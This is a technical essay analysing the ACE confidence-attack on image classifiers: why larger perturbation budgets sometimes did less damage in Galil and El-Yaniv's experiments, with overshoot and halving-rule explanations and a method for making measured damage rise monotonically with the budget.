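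Damage rises with the budget throughout this table, and the other two measures show the same trend. ResNet50's NLL rose from 0.963 with no attack to 3.237 at ε = 0.005, and its Brier score rose from 0.336 to 0.718.

A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the image in an ordinary file would usually round the change away. An attacker using this budget must be able to feed unrounded numbers to the model.

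Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked ensembles of ResNet50 networks, which held up better than a single network at small budgets. At ε = 0.0005, AURC rose to 269 for a single network but only to 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005, the figures were close, at 555.4 and 510.5. Adversarial training gave a similar result. An adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 had an AURC of 144.7 at ε = 0.0005, half that of the ordinary version, but 569.9 at ε = 0.005, slightly worse than the ordinary version. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that such training brings no significant robustness against ACE, which seems right for the larger budget but too harsh for the smaller one.

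### Black-box tests: AURC rises, but the curves cross

For the black-box tests, Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradient on a proxy, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks that did not include the target. They raised the budgets tenfold, to a maximum of 0.05. They also attacked an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, once with a proxy ensemble of other ResNet50s and once with a "foreign" proxy of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG networks.

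| Target | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 81 | 209.8 | 359.7 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 |
| Five ResNet50s, ResNet50 proxy | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381 |
| Five ResNet50s, foreign proxy | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |

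AURC rises along every row. The attack does the most damage when the proxy and the target share an architecture, as the last two rows show. That is probably why ResNet50 is damaged so much more than the other single networks at ε = 0.005. But the next tenfold increase in the budget raises its AURC by less than 5%.

The risk-coverage curves are less regular. At high coverage, the curve for ε = 0.005 sometimes lies above the curve for ε = 0.05, which means that the smaller budget produced the higher selective risk. Galil and El-Yaniv report four such cases:

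| Target | Proxy | Coverage at which ε = 0.005 did more damage than ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ten ResNet50s | Above 0.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | Ten ResNet50s | At 0.6 |
| Five ResNet50s | Other ResNet50s | Above 0.45, slightly |
| Five ResNet50s | Foreign networks | Above 0.8, slightly |

They add that for ResNet50, too, the most damaging budget depends on the coverage, though they give no figure.

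Such a crossing can occur with just ten predictions, three of them wrong. Suppose one attack moves the wrong predictions to places 3, 4 and 5 in the ranking, while another moves two of them to places 1 and 2 but leaves the third in last place. AURC weights the top places heavily, so it is 0.34 after the first attack and 0.50 after the second. Yet a user who keeps the six top-ranked predictions gets three errors after the first attack and two after the second.

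Something similar must have happened to VGG16. The total number of errors is fixed, so a lower selective risk means more errors among the predictions the user rejects. The larger budget therefore left more wrong predictions at the bottom of the ranking than the smaller one did.

Which budget does more harm then depends on the user's coverage. For example, a clinic that accepts 80% of VGG16's answers would get more errors under the smaller budget.

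ResNet50's NLL under the black-box attack also fell, from 2.615 at ε = 0.005 to 2.494 at ε = 0.05, while its AURC and Brier score rose slightly. The average log-probability of the true class was therefore somewhat higher at the larger budget. Galil and El-Yaniv do not comment on this result.

The small gaps for the ensembles are weak evidence on their own, because the paper has no error bars and the crossings come from comparing plotted curves. If these were the only cases, imperfect proxies might explain the effect.

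### White-box tests with dropout variance: AURC itself falls

The largest falls appear in the paper's supplement, in a white-box test that needed no proxy. Galil and El-Yaniv ran MobileNetV2 and VGG16 with Monte Carlo dropout and used the variance across ten passes as the confidence score. The direct version of ACE followed the gradient of that variance, while the indirect version followed the gradient of the softmax score from a single pass with dropout off. In both cases the user still ranked the predictions by variance.

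| Network | Score that ACE targeted | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Change in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Softmax | 120.4 | 370.6 | 624.3 | 444.9 | −29% |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance | 119.5 | 322.3 | 453.2 | 414.3 | −9% |
| VGG16 | Softmax | 112.1 | 361.6 | 565.9 | 448 | −21% |
| VGG16 | Variance | 112.4 | 297.1 | 414.5 | 394.3 | −5% |

The damage at ε = 0.05 is still severe. All four values are well above the 270 to 285 that a random ranking would give, and above the values at ε = 0.0005. But the tenfold increase in budget from 0.005 undid a good part of the attack's effect. The table covers only three budgets, each ten times the last, so the peak could lie anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.05.

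MobileNetV2's AURC under the softmax-targeted attack was already at about 97% of its worst possible value at ε = 0.005, so it had almost no room to get worse. That limit would explain a plateau at higher ε, but not a drop of 29%. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes such a plateau for an attack that lowers confidence, where raising ε changed little because the attack had nearly reached its peak at low values.

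ACE did take larger steps with the larger budget. For MobileNetV2 with softmax as the target, the average step size (the effective ε) rose about sevenfold, from 0.00194 to 0.01377, but the attack did less damage.

AURC fell only for the variance score, but the score may not be the cause. This was the only white-box ImageNet test that went up to ε = 0.05. The white-box tests with softmax, dropout entropy and ensembles all stopped at 0.005, the budget at which the variance results were also at their worst. Galil and El-Yaniv say they added the larger value here to show that "values too large may lower ACE potency". The same fall might well have appeared with the other scores if they had tested those at 0.05 too.

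Second, NLL and the Brier score, which use the class probabilities and not the variance, also fell in all four rows. For MobileNetV2 with softmax as the target, NLL fell from 3.769 to 2.623 and the Brier score from 0.799 to 0.682. For VGG16, NLL fell from 3.771 to 2.642 and the Brier score from 0.753 to 0.679. The larger step therefore did less harm to the probabilities too, which suggests that the step is at least partly responsible.

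Dropout makes the label check less strict, because the network may classify the same image differently on each pass. But accuracy in these tests drifted by only up to about 0.15 percentage points, which is far too little to explain changes of this size in AURC.

### Attacking softmax when the user relies on another score

In white-box tests, Galil and El-Yaniv often distorted a confidence score more effectively by following the gradient of softmax than by following the gradient of the score itself. They compared the two approaches for dropout variance, dropout entropy and the output of SelectiveNet. SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output, the selector head, that learns which predictions to keep for a chosen coverage. The SelectiveNet tests used CIFAR-10, where error rates are low, so their AURC values are much smaller. All values below are for ε = 0.005.

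| Score in use | Network | AURC, attack on that score | AURC, attack on softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 30 passes | MobileNetV2 | 587.6 | 622.9 |
| Entropy, 10 passes | MobileNetV2 | 587.9 | 625.6 |
| Entropy, 30 passes | VGG16 | 433.9 | 502.9 |
| Entropy, 10 passes | VGG16 | 521.2 | 408 |
| Variance, 10 passes | MobileNetV2 | 453.2 | 624.3 |
| Variance, 10 passes | VGG16 | 414.5 | 565.9 |
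| Selector head | SelectiveNet with ResNet18 | 132.1 | 150.1 |
| Selector head | SelectiveNet with VGG16 | 116.1 | 122.5 |

Softmax was the better target in seven of the eight rows. The exception is VGG16 with ten passes and entropy as the score, where the direct attack did clearly more damage. In that row, NLL under the softmax attack was almost the same as with 30 passes (3.777 against 3.725), but AURC was almost 100 points lower. Galil and El-Yaniv take the VGG16 results as a sign that more passes can make the indirect attack stronger. But there are only two networks and one large difference, so this could equally be an accident of one run.

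At the smallest budget, the order reversed for entropy. With ε = 0.00005 and 30 passes, MobileNetV2 reached 110.8 under the direct attack and 109.4 under the indirect one. By ε = 0.0005, softmax was ahead. This would be expected if the gradient of a score is a good guide very close to the image and a worse one further away.

For SelectiveNet, the most important figure is the selective risk at the coverage the network actually provides. With ResNet18 as its base, that coverage was 0.648 and the risk was 0.12% without an attack. At ε = 0.005, the risk rose to 7.5% when ACE targeted the selector head and 8.0% when it targeted softmax. With VGG16, the risk was 0.67% without an attack and rose to 7.7% and 8.3% under the same two attacks.

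Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that softmax gives the attacker direct control over a prediction's distance from the decision boundary, which other scores reflect less directly, but they did not test this. They used softmax as the target in all their black-box attacks on dropout, with no dropout in the proxy. In those attacks, with entropy as the score, AURC rose at every budget, to 275.2 for MobileNetV2 and 261.1 for VGG16 at ε = 0.05 with 30 passes. Plain softmax scores did somewhat worse, with AURCs of 317.8 and 298.2. The number of passes made almost no difference.

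The choice of target also affects how large the fall in the variance tests looks. On MobileNetV2, the softmax attack led the variance attack by 171 points of AURC at ε = 0.005, but by only 31 points at ε = 0.05. Much of the steep fall in the softmax rows is therefore the loss of this lead.

### The suggestion to take many steps

Galil and El-Yaniv offer two possible explanations for the crossing curves. The effect may be inherent to black-box attacks of this kind, or many of the images may lose their "adversarial trajectory" because the steps are too large, meaning that the direction that was right at the original image is wrong by the end of the step.

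The dropout results suggest that the first explanation is at least incomplete, because AURC fell in a white-box attack. They fit the second explanation better but don't establish it, because neither the paper nor its supplement measures how κ changes along the step or how often the sign of the gradient flips before the step ends.

In their closing remarks, Galil and El-Yaniv suggest a remedy: ACE could optimise its perturbation iteratively, as BIM and PGD do. They write that this may make the attack stronger and "may also fix the artifacts of larger values of ε". They regard the gap between the budget and the effective ε as unspent resources, and add that iterating might use more of the budget and so raise the effective ε.

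They did not test any of this, as every result in the paper comes from an attack that computes one gradient per image. Their wording is suitably cautious. The artefacts they refer to are the crossings in selective risk for softmax scores and ensembles under black-box attack. Their suggestion does not cover the fall in AURC with dropout variance, although that fall is larger and occurs where the attacker has the exact gradient.

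An attack that uses more of its budget does not necessarily do more damage. In the dropout tests, ACE took much longer steps at ε = 0.05 than at 0.005 but did less damage. To do more, a multi-step attack would have to choose better directions as well as move further. Other researchers have since built attacks that could do this. One of them, a generalisation of ACE by Emde and colleagues, takes up to 100 PGD steps and stops when the label changes.

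## Why one large step can do less damage than a small one

ACE moves each image along a fixed line, and a larger budget only lets it move further. A larger budget might still do less harm for four reasons, each of which would show up differently in the data. First, the step may overshoot, so that the score moves the way the attacker wants and then comes back. Second, ACE's halving rule may leave some images with shorter steps under the larger budget. Third, the attack may follow the gradient of a different score from the one the user relies on. Fourth, in a black-box attack, the proxy's gradient may be a poor guide to how the target model behaves far from the original image.

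| Cause | Images it affects most | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Those that take the longest steps | A fall even in white-box attacks, and in the targeted score itself |
| Halving | Right predictions near a decision boundary | Damage that rises and falls repeatedly as ε grows, in a pattern that depends on the shrink factor |
| Mismatched target | Any | A fall in the score the user relies on, while the targeted score keeps getting worse |
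| Poor transfer | Any | A fall in black-box attacks only |

### The overshoot formula

Let g be the input gradient of κ and s the list of its signs. To lower the confidence of a right prediction, ACE moves the image to x − εs. The straight-line approximation predicts that this removes ε‖g‖₁ of confidence. The next term in the approximation accounts for the change in slope along the way:

confidence removed ≈ ε‖g‖₁ − ½cε²

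Here c is the curvature of κ along s, the rate at which its slope changes as the image moves. If c is positive, the slope flattens as the step grows and eventually reverses. The confidence removed peaks at ε = ‖g‖₁/c, where it is half the linear estimate. It falls back to zero at twice that ε, and any larger step raises the confidence. If c is negative, the curvature increases the confidence removed, which keeps growing with ε. For wrong predictions, ACE moves to x + εs instead, so the same formula with the sign of c reversed gives the confidence added.

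For example, an image with 150,528 pixel values might have a confidence of 0.80, ‖g‖₁ = 100 and c = 20,000. This ‖g‖₁ means an average slope of about 0.0007 per pixel value.

| Step ε | Straight-line prediction | Confidence removed | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.0075 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
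| 0.011 | 1.10 | −0.11 | 0.91 |

A step of 0.0075 does no more than one of 0.0025, and a step of 0.01 achieves nothing. (In the two-pixel example earlier, ‖g‖₁ is 11 and c is 200, which puts the best single step at 0.055.)

### Curvature in a network made of linear pieces

Many image networks, including ResNet50 and VGG16, are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region every logit is an exactly linear function of the pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, point out that the second derivatives of the logits are then exactly zero, which makes the textbook definition of curvature useless here. They measure how much the gradient changes over a finite distance h instead:

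[∇J(x + hs) − ∇J(x)] / h

In these networks, c therefore mostly describes how much the gradient changes after the image crosses a number of region boundaries. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that neighbouring regions tend to have similar gradients, so a gradient need not lose much of its usefulness at one boundary and can remain useful across several regions.

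Softmax adds some curvature even inside a single region, but this curvature can't make ACE overshoot on a correct prediction. When all the logits change at constant rates along a line, −ln p is a convex function for every class, so its slope never decreases. Once a class begins to lose probability along that line, it keeps losing it. ACE can overshoot while lowering confidence only if the gradients of the logits themselves change.

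Raising the confidence of a wrong prediction is different, because the step can also raise the probability of a third class. Suppose the network predicts class A, with a logit 0.5 above B's and 5 above C's. Each unit of movement widens A's lead over B by 5 but narrows its lead over C by 1. A's probability starts at 62% and reaches 98% after one unit, then drops to 88% after three units and 73% after four. The label is still A, so ACE would accept the four-unit step.

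### How far input gradients stay valid

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move before the gradient stops predicting the network's response. They tested seven trained image encoders (networks without their final classification layer), including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation at which the response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in size or in direction. They call the size of this perturbation the departure scale and express it as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, in levels from 0 to 255. A sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount, so ACE's budgets convert directly to this measure.

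| Distance | Levels |
|---|---|
| Median departure scale, ResNet-50, most sensitive direction | 0.007 or less |
| Median departure scale, random directions, three supervised encoders | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| ACE, ε = 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| Median departure scale, random directions, DINOv2 (the longest of the seven) | 0.31 |
| ACE, ε = 0.005 | 1.3 |
| ACE, ε = 0.05 | 13 |

In random directions, the gradient is accurate over a distance roughly equal to ACE's smallest black-box budget. ACE's largest black-box budget is about 100 times that distance.

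The prediction is less accurate in the directions an attacker would choose than in random ones. Along the direction to which an encoder is most sensitive, the response fell short of the prediction from the start. At about one level, its squared length was at most 3.2% of the predicted value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found a related pattern in the loss of a CIFAR-10 network, where the gradient had a cosine of 0.43 with the direction of greatest curvature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. This means that the gradient changes quickly in the direction the attack takes. It isn't direct evidence of overshoot, because the curvature in their analysis bends the loss upwards, which helps a label attack.

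The measurement closest to ACE comes from work on ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) perturb each image by one sign step that raises its softmax score, as ACE does to wrong predictions. The step tends to raise confidence more for ordinary images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. A very large ε made detection worse, and Liang and colleagues thought this was probably because the second and higher-order terms were no longer negligible.

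Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ODIN's step on four ImageNet classifiers. The step is 0.0014, or 0.36 levels, and the median departure scale along it was between 0.015 and 0.13 levels. The log of the score rose for at least 97.8% of images, but by a median of 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, depending on the classifier and the image set. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before applying softmax, which makes the log score almost linear in the logits, so the shortfall comes from the encoder.

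These figures also allow a rough test of the overshoot formula, in which a step that achieves 50% of its predicted effect is exactly at the peak. Shares of 31% and 64% would put the peak at about 0.0010 and 0.0019, and the return to zero at about 0.0020 and 0.0039. ACE should then have been useless at 0.005, but it did the most damage at that value in the white-box tests. The networks and the scores differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. More likely, the parabola describes only the beginning of the curve. The slope falls quickly at first, as the formula assumes, but then stays close to zero for some distance instead of becoming sharply negative.

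Another measurement by Szymkowiak and colleagues supports this reading. They tracked how fast an encoder's output changes as an image moves in a random direction. After 1.0 to 2.7 levels, this rate was almost unrelated to its starting value (a normalised inner product below 0.1). If the slope is only unrelated to the original, the damage plateaus on average. For the damage to fall, the slope has to oppose the attack over a good part of the step, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does so between 0.005 and 0.05.

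Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, assumed that one-step confidence attacks have a best step size. They tried six step sizes from 0.0025 to 0.08, each twice the last, and picked the one that gave the highest total confidence on a set of ordinary images. Because the true peak might lie between two of these values, they suggested halving the chosen step size. Halving it maintained or improved detection performance for all the scores they tried.

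Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training did little to extend the range over which the gradient is accurate, even though it makes networks more linear and so might be expected to remove overshoot. For ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 budgets, the median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 levels. With ℓ∞ budgets of up to 4/255, it rose from 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.46, and with 8/255 it fell to 0.09. By contrast, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a linearity error about 100 times smaller in robustly trained ImageNet models than in an ordinary one.

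The two results are compatible because the first is an absolute error and the second is a relative error. Adversarial training shrinks the gradient as well as the error. The overshoot formula peaks at a step length of ‖g‖₁/c, so if training divides both ‖g‖₁ and c by 100, the attack does far less damage, but the damage still peaks at the same step length.

### Steps that go up and down like a saw

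ACE's halving rule can reduce the damage even if κ changes steadily along the line. Let b be the distance at which a correct prediction changes class. ACE tries ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, and accepts the first step shorter than b. The accepted step is therefore between b/2 and b, and its exact length depends on the starting point.

For b = 0.003, a budget of 0.005 is halved once, giving a step of 0.0025. A budget of 0.05 is halved five times, because 0.003125 is still too long, and gives a shorter step of 0.0015625. But for b = 0.004, the larger budget gives the longer step, 0.003125, while the smaller one still gives 0.0025. As ε grows, the accepted step for one image rises to b, drops to b/2, and rises again, with a drop each time ε passes b, 2b, 4b and so on.

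| Budget ε | Accepted step, b = 0.003 | Accepted step, b = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 0.0031 | 0.00155 | 0.0031 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0059 | 0.00295 | 0.00295 |
| 0.0061 | 0.001525 | 0.00305 |
| 0.05 | 0.0015625 | 0.003125 |

Over thousands of images with different values of b, these effects should largely cancel. For example, when b is between 0.0025 and 0.005, a budget of 0.005 gives a step 1.6 times as long as a budget of 0.05 if b is below 0.003125, while the larger budget gives a step 1.25 times as long if b is above that. If b is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a third of these images fall in the lower group, and the geometric mean of the ratio between the two steps is exactly 1. The same pattern repeats in every lower range of b. Real images won't be spread quite so evenly, so a small difference may remain, but it seems unlikely to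 lower AURC by 29%.

Changing ACE's shrink factor from 0.5 to 0.9 would show whether halving causes the fall in damage. Every accepted step would then be at least 90% of b, provided ACE had enough tries, and the sawtooth pattern would almost disappear. If the fall in damage remained, halving could not be its cause.

### Wrong predictions take almost the whole step

Halving applies mainly to correct predictions. ACE pushes incorrect ones away from the decision boundary, so their labels should rarely change and they should take nearly the full step, whatever its size. Galil and El-Yaniv report only averages over all images, so this split is an inference, but the averages from their dropout tests can be used to check it. The table uses the attacks that targeted softmax. Its fourth column shows how much the incorrect predictions would add to the average if they all took the full step.

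| Network | ε | Average effective ε | Wrong predictions' part at full step | Left for each right prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (28% wrong) | 0.005 | 0.00194 | 0.00142 | 0.0007 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.05 | 0.01377 | 0.01414 | Less than zero |
| VGG16 (27% wrong) | 0.005 | 0.00185 | 0.00134 | 0.0007 |
| VGG16 | 0.05 | 0.01514 | 0.01344 | 0.0023 |

The fit is close but not exact. For MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.05, full steps for all wrong predictions would slightly exceed the reported average, so some of those steps must have been halved. If right predictions moved by 0.0007, as they did at the smaller budget, wrong ones moved by about 0.047 on average, which is 94% of the budget, or 12 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Wrong predictions therefore moved nearly ten times as far as before, while right ones hardly moved any further.

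Other splits would give the same averages, and right predictions could in principle account for much of the increase. But at ε = 0.005 their average step was at most 0.0027, even if wrong predictions didn't move at all, so many right predictions had already crossed a boundary. To take a much longer step at ε = 0.05, an image would have to cross into another class and then back into its original one. This may happen occasionally, and in VGG16 only about 3% of right predictions would have to take the full step of 0.05 to explain the increase from 0.0007 to 0.0023.

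The argument is weaker when ACE targets dropout variance, because lowering the variance doesn't necessarily move an image away from the boundary. At ε = 0.05, the average effective ε was 0.00984 for MobileNetV2 and 0.01078 for VGG16. The average step for wrong predictions was therefore at most about 70% of the full step for MobileNetV2 and 80% for VGG16.

If the larger budget mostly affects wrong predictions, they should also account for most of the reduction in damage. The NLL results support this. For MobileNetV2 under the softmax attack, NLL fell by 1.15 between ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.05. A right prediction at a two-way tie has an NLL of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If every right prediction had gone from such a tie to complete certainty, the average NLL over all images would have fallen by only 0.50. The remaining 0.65 would have to come from the 28% of predictions that were wrong, an average fall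 of 2.3 for each. The probability of the true class on a typical wrong prediction would then have risen about tenfold when ACE took the longer step. Right predictions could explain the whole fall only if their typical confidence rose from about 20% under the smaller budget to 100% under the larger one.

For the true class, −ln p rose up to a step of 0.005 and then fell, which also shows that the gradients of the logits changed along the step. If the gradients had been constant, −ln p would have been convex along the line and, once rising, would have kept rising. This argument is approximate because the probabilities in these tests are averages over ten dropout passes, which need not be exactly convex in this way. Still, it makes a third class with steadily rising logits an unlikely explanation on its own. Overshoot on wrong predictions, caused by the change in gradients, fits the figures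 best.

### Transfer and a mismatched target are not enough

AURC fell in the dropout tests, which used no proxy, so poor transfer can't be the only cause of non-monotone damage. Poor transfer may still contribute to the crossing curves in the black-box tests.

AURC fell most when ACE targeted softmax but the user relied on variance. This mismatch may explain why those falls were larger, since the long step might have continued to distort softmax while having less effect on the variance. But the mismatch can't be the only cause either, because AURC also fell, by 9% and 5%, when ACE targeted the variance itself.

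Two falls of that size are weak evidence. The variance comes from ten random passes, and ACE's gradient uses different passes from those that later rank the predictions. Without error bars, we can't tell how much AURC varies by chance. However, NLL and the Brier score fell along with AURC.

### Which causes more steps could remove

Iteration addresses overshoot more directly than it addresses the other causes, because the attack recomputes the gradient after each small step and can keep the best iterate. Recomputing the gradient can make an attack much stronger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, 0.5% under seven PGD steps and 0.2% under twenty. After extra training on adversarial examples, which made the network's loss much less curved, the gap was small, with accuracy at 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9%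 under twenty PGD steps.

Choosing a better step length can reduce some of the overshoot without iteration. To check the label, ACE already runs the network at each step it tries. In a white-box attack, it could read κ from the same run, try a few shorter steps and return the one with the most damaging score. This would take a few forward passes and no extra gradients. Researchers who use one-step attacks to train robust networks have found similar remedies. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to about 7/255 worked as well as adding a random start. *SORA* (2026) adapts the step to the network and uses less than the full budget when ε is large. Step length is especially important in one-step training because the training itself can distort the loss surface. But changing only the length still limits ACE to points on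 a single line.

Iteration would also reduce the saw effect. An attack that moves in steps of α and checks the label after each step stops within α of the boundary, whereas ACE may stop only halfway to it. Using a gentler shrink factor in ACE has much the same effect and takes less computation.

Taking more steps doesn't correct a mismatched objective, because the attack still increases the wrong function, just more efficiently. More steps also don't correct for a proxy that differs from the target model. If the attack uses the proxy's exact gradient at every step, it may even adapt to details that the two models don't share.

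## When damage must grow with the budget

A larger budget never forces an attacker to do less damage. The hope that BIM or PGD would cure ACE's odd results takes this from what an attacker could do to what an experiment will measure. That step needs four premises:

1. The worst case for a single image can't shrink as ε grows.
2. The attack finds that worst case.
3. When the attack does more damage to single scores, the measure of damage rises too.
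4. The attack computes its perturbations on the model under attack.

### Nested sets

Let A(ε) be the set of perturbations open to a confidence attack on an image x. It contains every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i that leaves the predicted class of x unchanged. Let D(δ) be the damage to the score, which is the fall in κ if the prediction is right and the rise in κ if it is wrong. The worst case is

W(ε) = max D(δ), over all δ in A(ε)

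If ε₁ < ε₂, every perturbation δ in the smaller cube is also in the larger one. The label condition doesn't depend on ε, so A(ε₂) contains all of A(ε₁). The maximum over a larger set can't be lower, so W(ε₁) ≤ W(ε₂). This holds even if the decision boundary cuts A(ε) into an irregular shape or separate pieces.

Damage need not grow with the budget for ACE, because ACE tries at most 15 points on one line instead of searching A(ε). A budget of 0.05 gives step lengths of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, while a budget of 0.005 gives 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on. The two lists have no step in common, because 10 is not a power of 2. Doubling the budget would preserve all but the shortest of the old steps, but ACE would still return the longest step that keeps the label, which may not be the most damaging.

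For label attacks, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds the same property into a definition. Each image has a smallest perturbation that changes its label, and the ideal curve gives the share of images for which this size exceeds ε, which can only fall as ε grows. If a real attack finds a perturbation of size d, the image counts as broken at every budget from d upwards. Because d may be larger than the smallest size that works, the estimated curve may be too high, but it never rises as the budget grows. Confidence attacks have no single size per image at which they succeed, since every further change in κ counts, so an experimenter needs another way to connect one budget with the next.

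### Why PGD gives no guarantee

An attack such as PGD works at one budget at a time, so drawing a curve of accuracy against budget normally requires a new run for each value of ε, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. Nothing carries over between runs, so a run with a larger budget can end at a less damaging point than a run with a smaller one.

Suppose the attack changes a single pixel of a correctly classified image, and the confidence removed depends on the change as follows, with smooth peaks at 0.02 and 0.10:

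| Change to the pixel | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence removed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

PGD starts at zero and uses the common step size of ε/4. With a budget of 0.04, it takes steps of 0.01 and removes 0.30 by reaching the peak at 0.02, where it stays. With a budget of 0.20, it takes steps of 0.05. The first step jumps over the high peak and the valley behind it, and the second lands on the lower peak, where the attack has removed only 0.20, so a budget five times as large does two thirds of the damage. The gradients are exact, and neither a thousand more steps nor keeping the best iterate would help. Keeping the step at 0.01 would fix this case, but PGD would still end at the lower peak from a random start at 0.07.

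Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe an extreme version of the problem, in which the perturbation has no limit. The allowed set then includes images of every class, so adversarial examples certainly exist, but a gradient attack can still get stuck in a flat region and find none. They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last point of the run even if that point had failed and an earlier one had succeeded.

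A better step-size rule may bring the attack closer to W(ε), but researchers disagree about which rule is better. Croce and Hein found APGD stronger than PGD with fixed steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that APGD is often the weaker of the two and argues that the original comparison was not entirely fair. AutoAttack combines several attacks, but Scionis and colleagues object that it gives users no way to tell how far its result is from the worst case, so high accuracy under attack may mean a strong defence or a weak attack.

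### Carrying the best perturbation forward

The experimenter can get damage that never falls without finding the worst case. It takes two habits, starting each budget from the best perturbation of the previous one and keeping the best iterate:

1. Put the budgets in ascending order. At the smallest, start from the original image.
2. Run the attack. Among all the points it visits that keep the label, *including the starting point*, save the one with the greatest damage D.
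3. Move to the next budget and start from the saved perturbation. It already lies inside the larger cube, so the projection leaves it alone.
4. Save the best point again, and continue to the largest budget.

At every budget, the previous winner is one of the candidates, so the new winner does at least as much damage. This is true for any number of steps, any step size and any search rule. In the one-pixel example, the run with a budget of 0.20 now starts at 0.02 and returns a point that removes at least 0.30.

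Its drawback is that an attack that starts on a small peak may stay there even when the larger cube contains a higher one. A second run from the original image or a random point reduces this risk, and the guarantee still holds if the better of the two results is kept. Another option, which takes less computation, is to run the attack separately at each budget and choose, for each image, the most damaging perturbation found at any budget up to ε.

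Pintor and colleagues keep a similar record by tracking the best loss so far within a run, which makes the curve monotonic. They also suggest wrapping any attack in a function that returns its best point. APGD, the attack by Croce and Hein, keeps such a record too. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses a method similar to the staged budgets. Its attack starts with a small ε and multiplies it by a fixed factor until it finds an adversarial example or reaches a cap.

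The guarantee comes from keeping a record, so taking many steps is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. ACE could have had the same guarantee. In the dropout test on MobileNetV2, an attacker with the largest budget could have reused the perturbations from the next-largest budget, which would have kept AURC at 624.3 instead of letting it fall to 444.9.

A running-best curve can't fall, so it can't show that the search has failed. Anyone testing whether PGD stops damage from falling as the budget grows should therefore report the separate runs as well as the running best.

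The record is also reliable only if the score stays the same each time the same input is evaluated. Monte Carlo dropout gives a slightly different score on every evaluation, so the best of 100 scores is partly luck, and evaluating that perturbation again may show less damage. Fixing which units dropout switches off restores the guarantee, but only for that set of units. If the attacker computes scores on a proxy, the record ranks perturbations by their effect on the proxy, which may differ from their effect on the target.

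### From single scores to selective risk

If increasing an attack's budget never lowers the confidence of a wrong prediction and never raises the confidence of a right one, AURC and the selective risk at every coverage must rise or stay level.

We assume that no two predictions share a score, as Galil and El-Yaniv do when they define AURC. If a correct prediction ranks below a wrong one under the smaller budget, it still does under the larger one, because the larger budget has not raised the correct prediction's score or lowered the wrong one's.

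Suppose w of the k most confident predictions under the smaller budget are wrong. If the top k under the larger budget contained fewer than w errors, at least one wrong prediction must have dropped out of the top k and at least one right prediction must have entered it. That right prediction would have overtaken the wrong one, which is impossible. So for every k, the number of errors in the top k can't fall. Selective risk is this number divided by k, and AURC is the mean of the selective risks, so neither can fall.

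The same holds for the measure Traub and colleagues prefer, which divides the errors by the total number of predictions. It also holds for a fixed threshold, because wrong predictions can only move above it and right ones can only move below it. The error rate among the kept predictions therefore can't fall as long as any are left.

An error can lose its place to another error, but this makes no difference to the count.

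The proof also implies that wherever the larger budget produced lower selective risk in the black-box tests, as it did for VGG16 at high coverage, it must have left some wrong predictions less confident, or some right ones more confident, than the smaller budget did. The curves therefore cross because of actual differences in confidence, not because of how selective risk is calculated.

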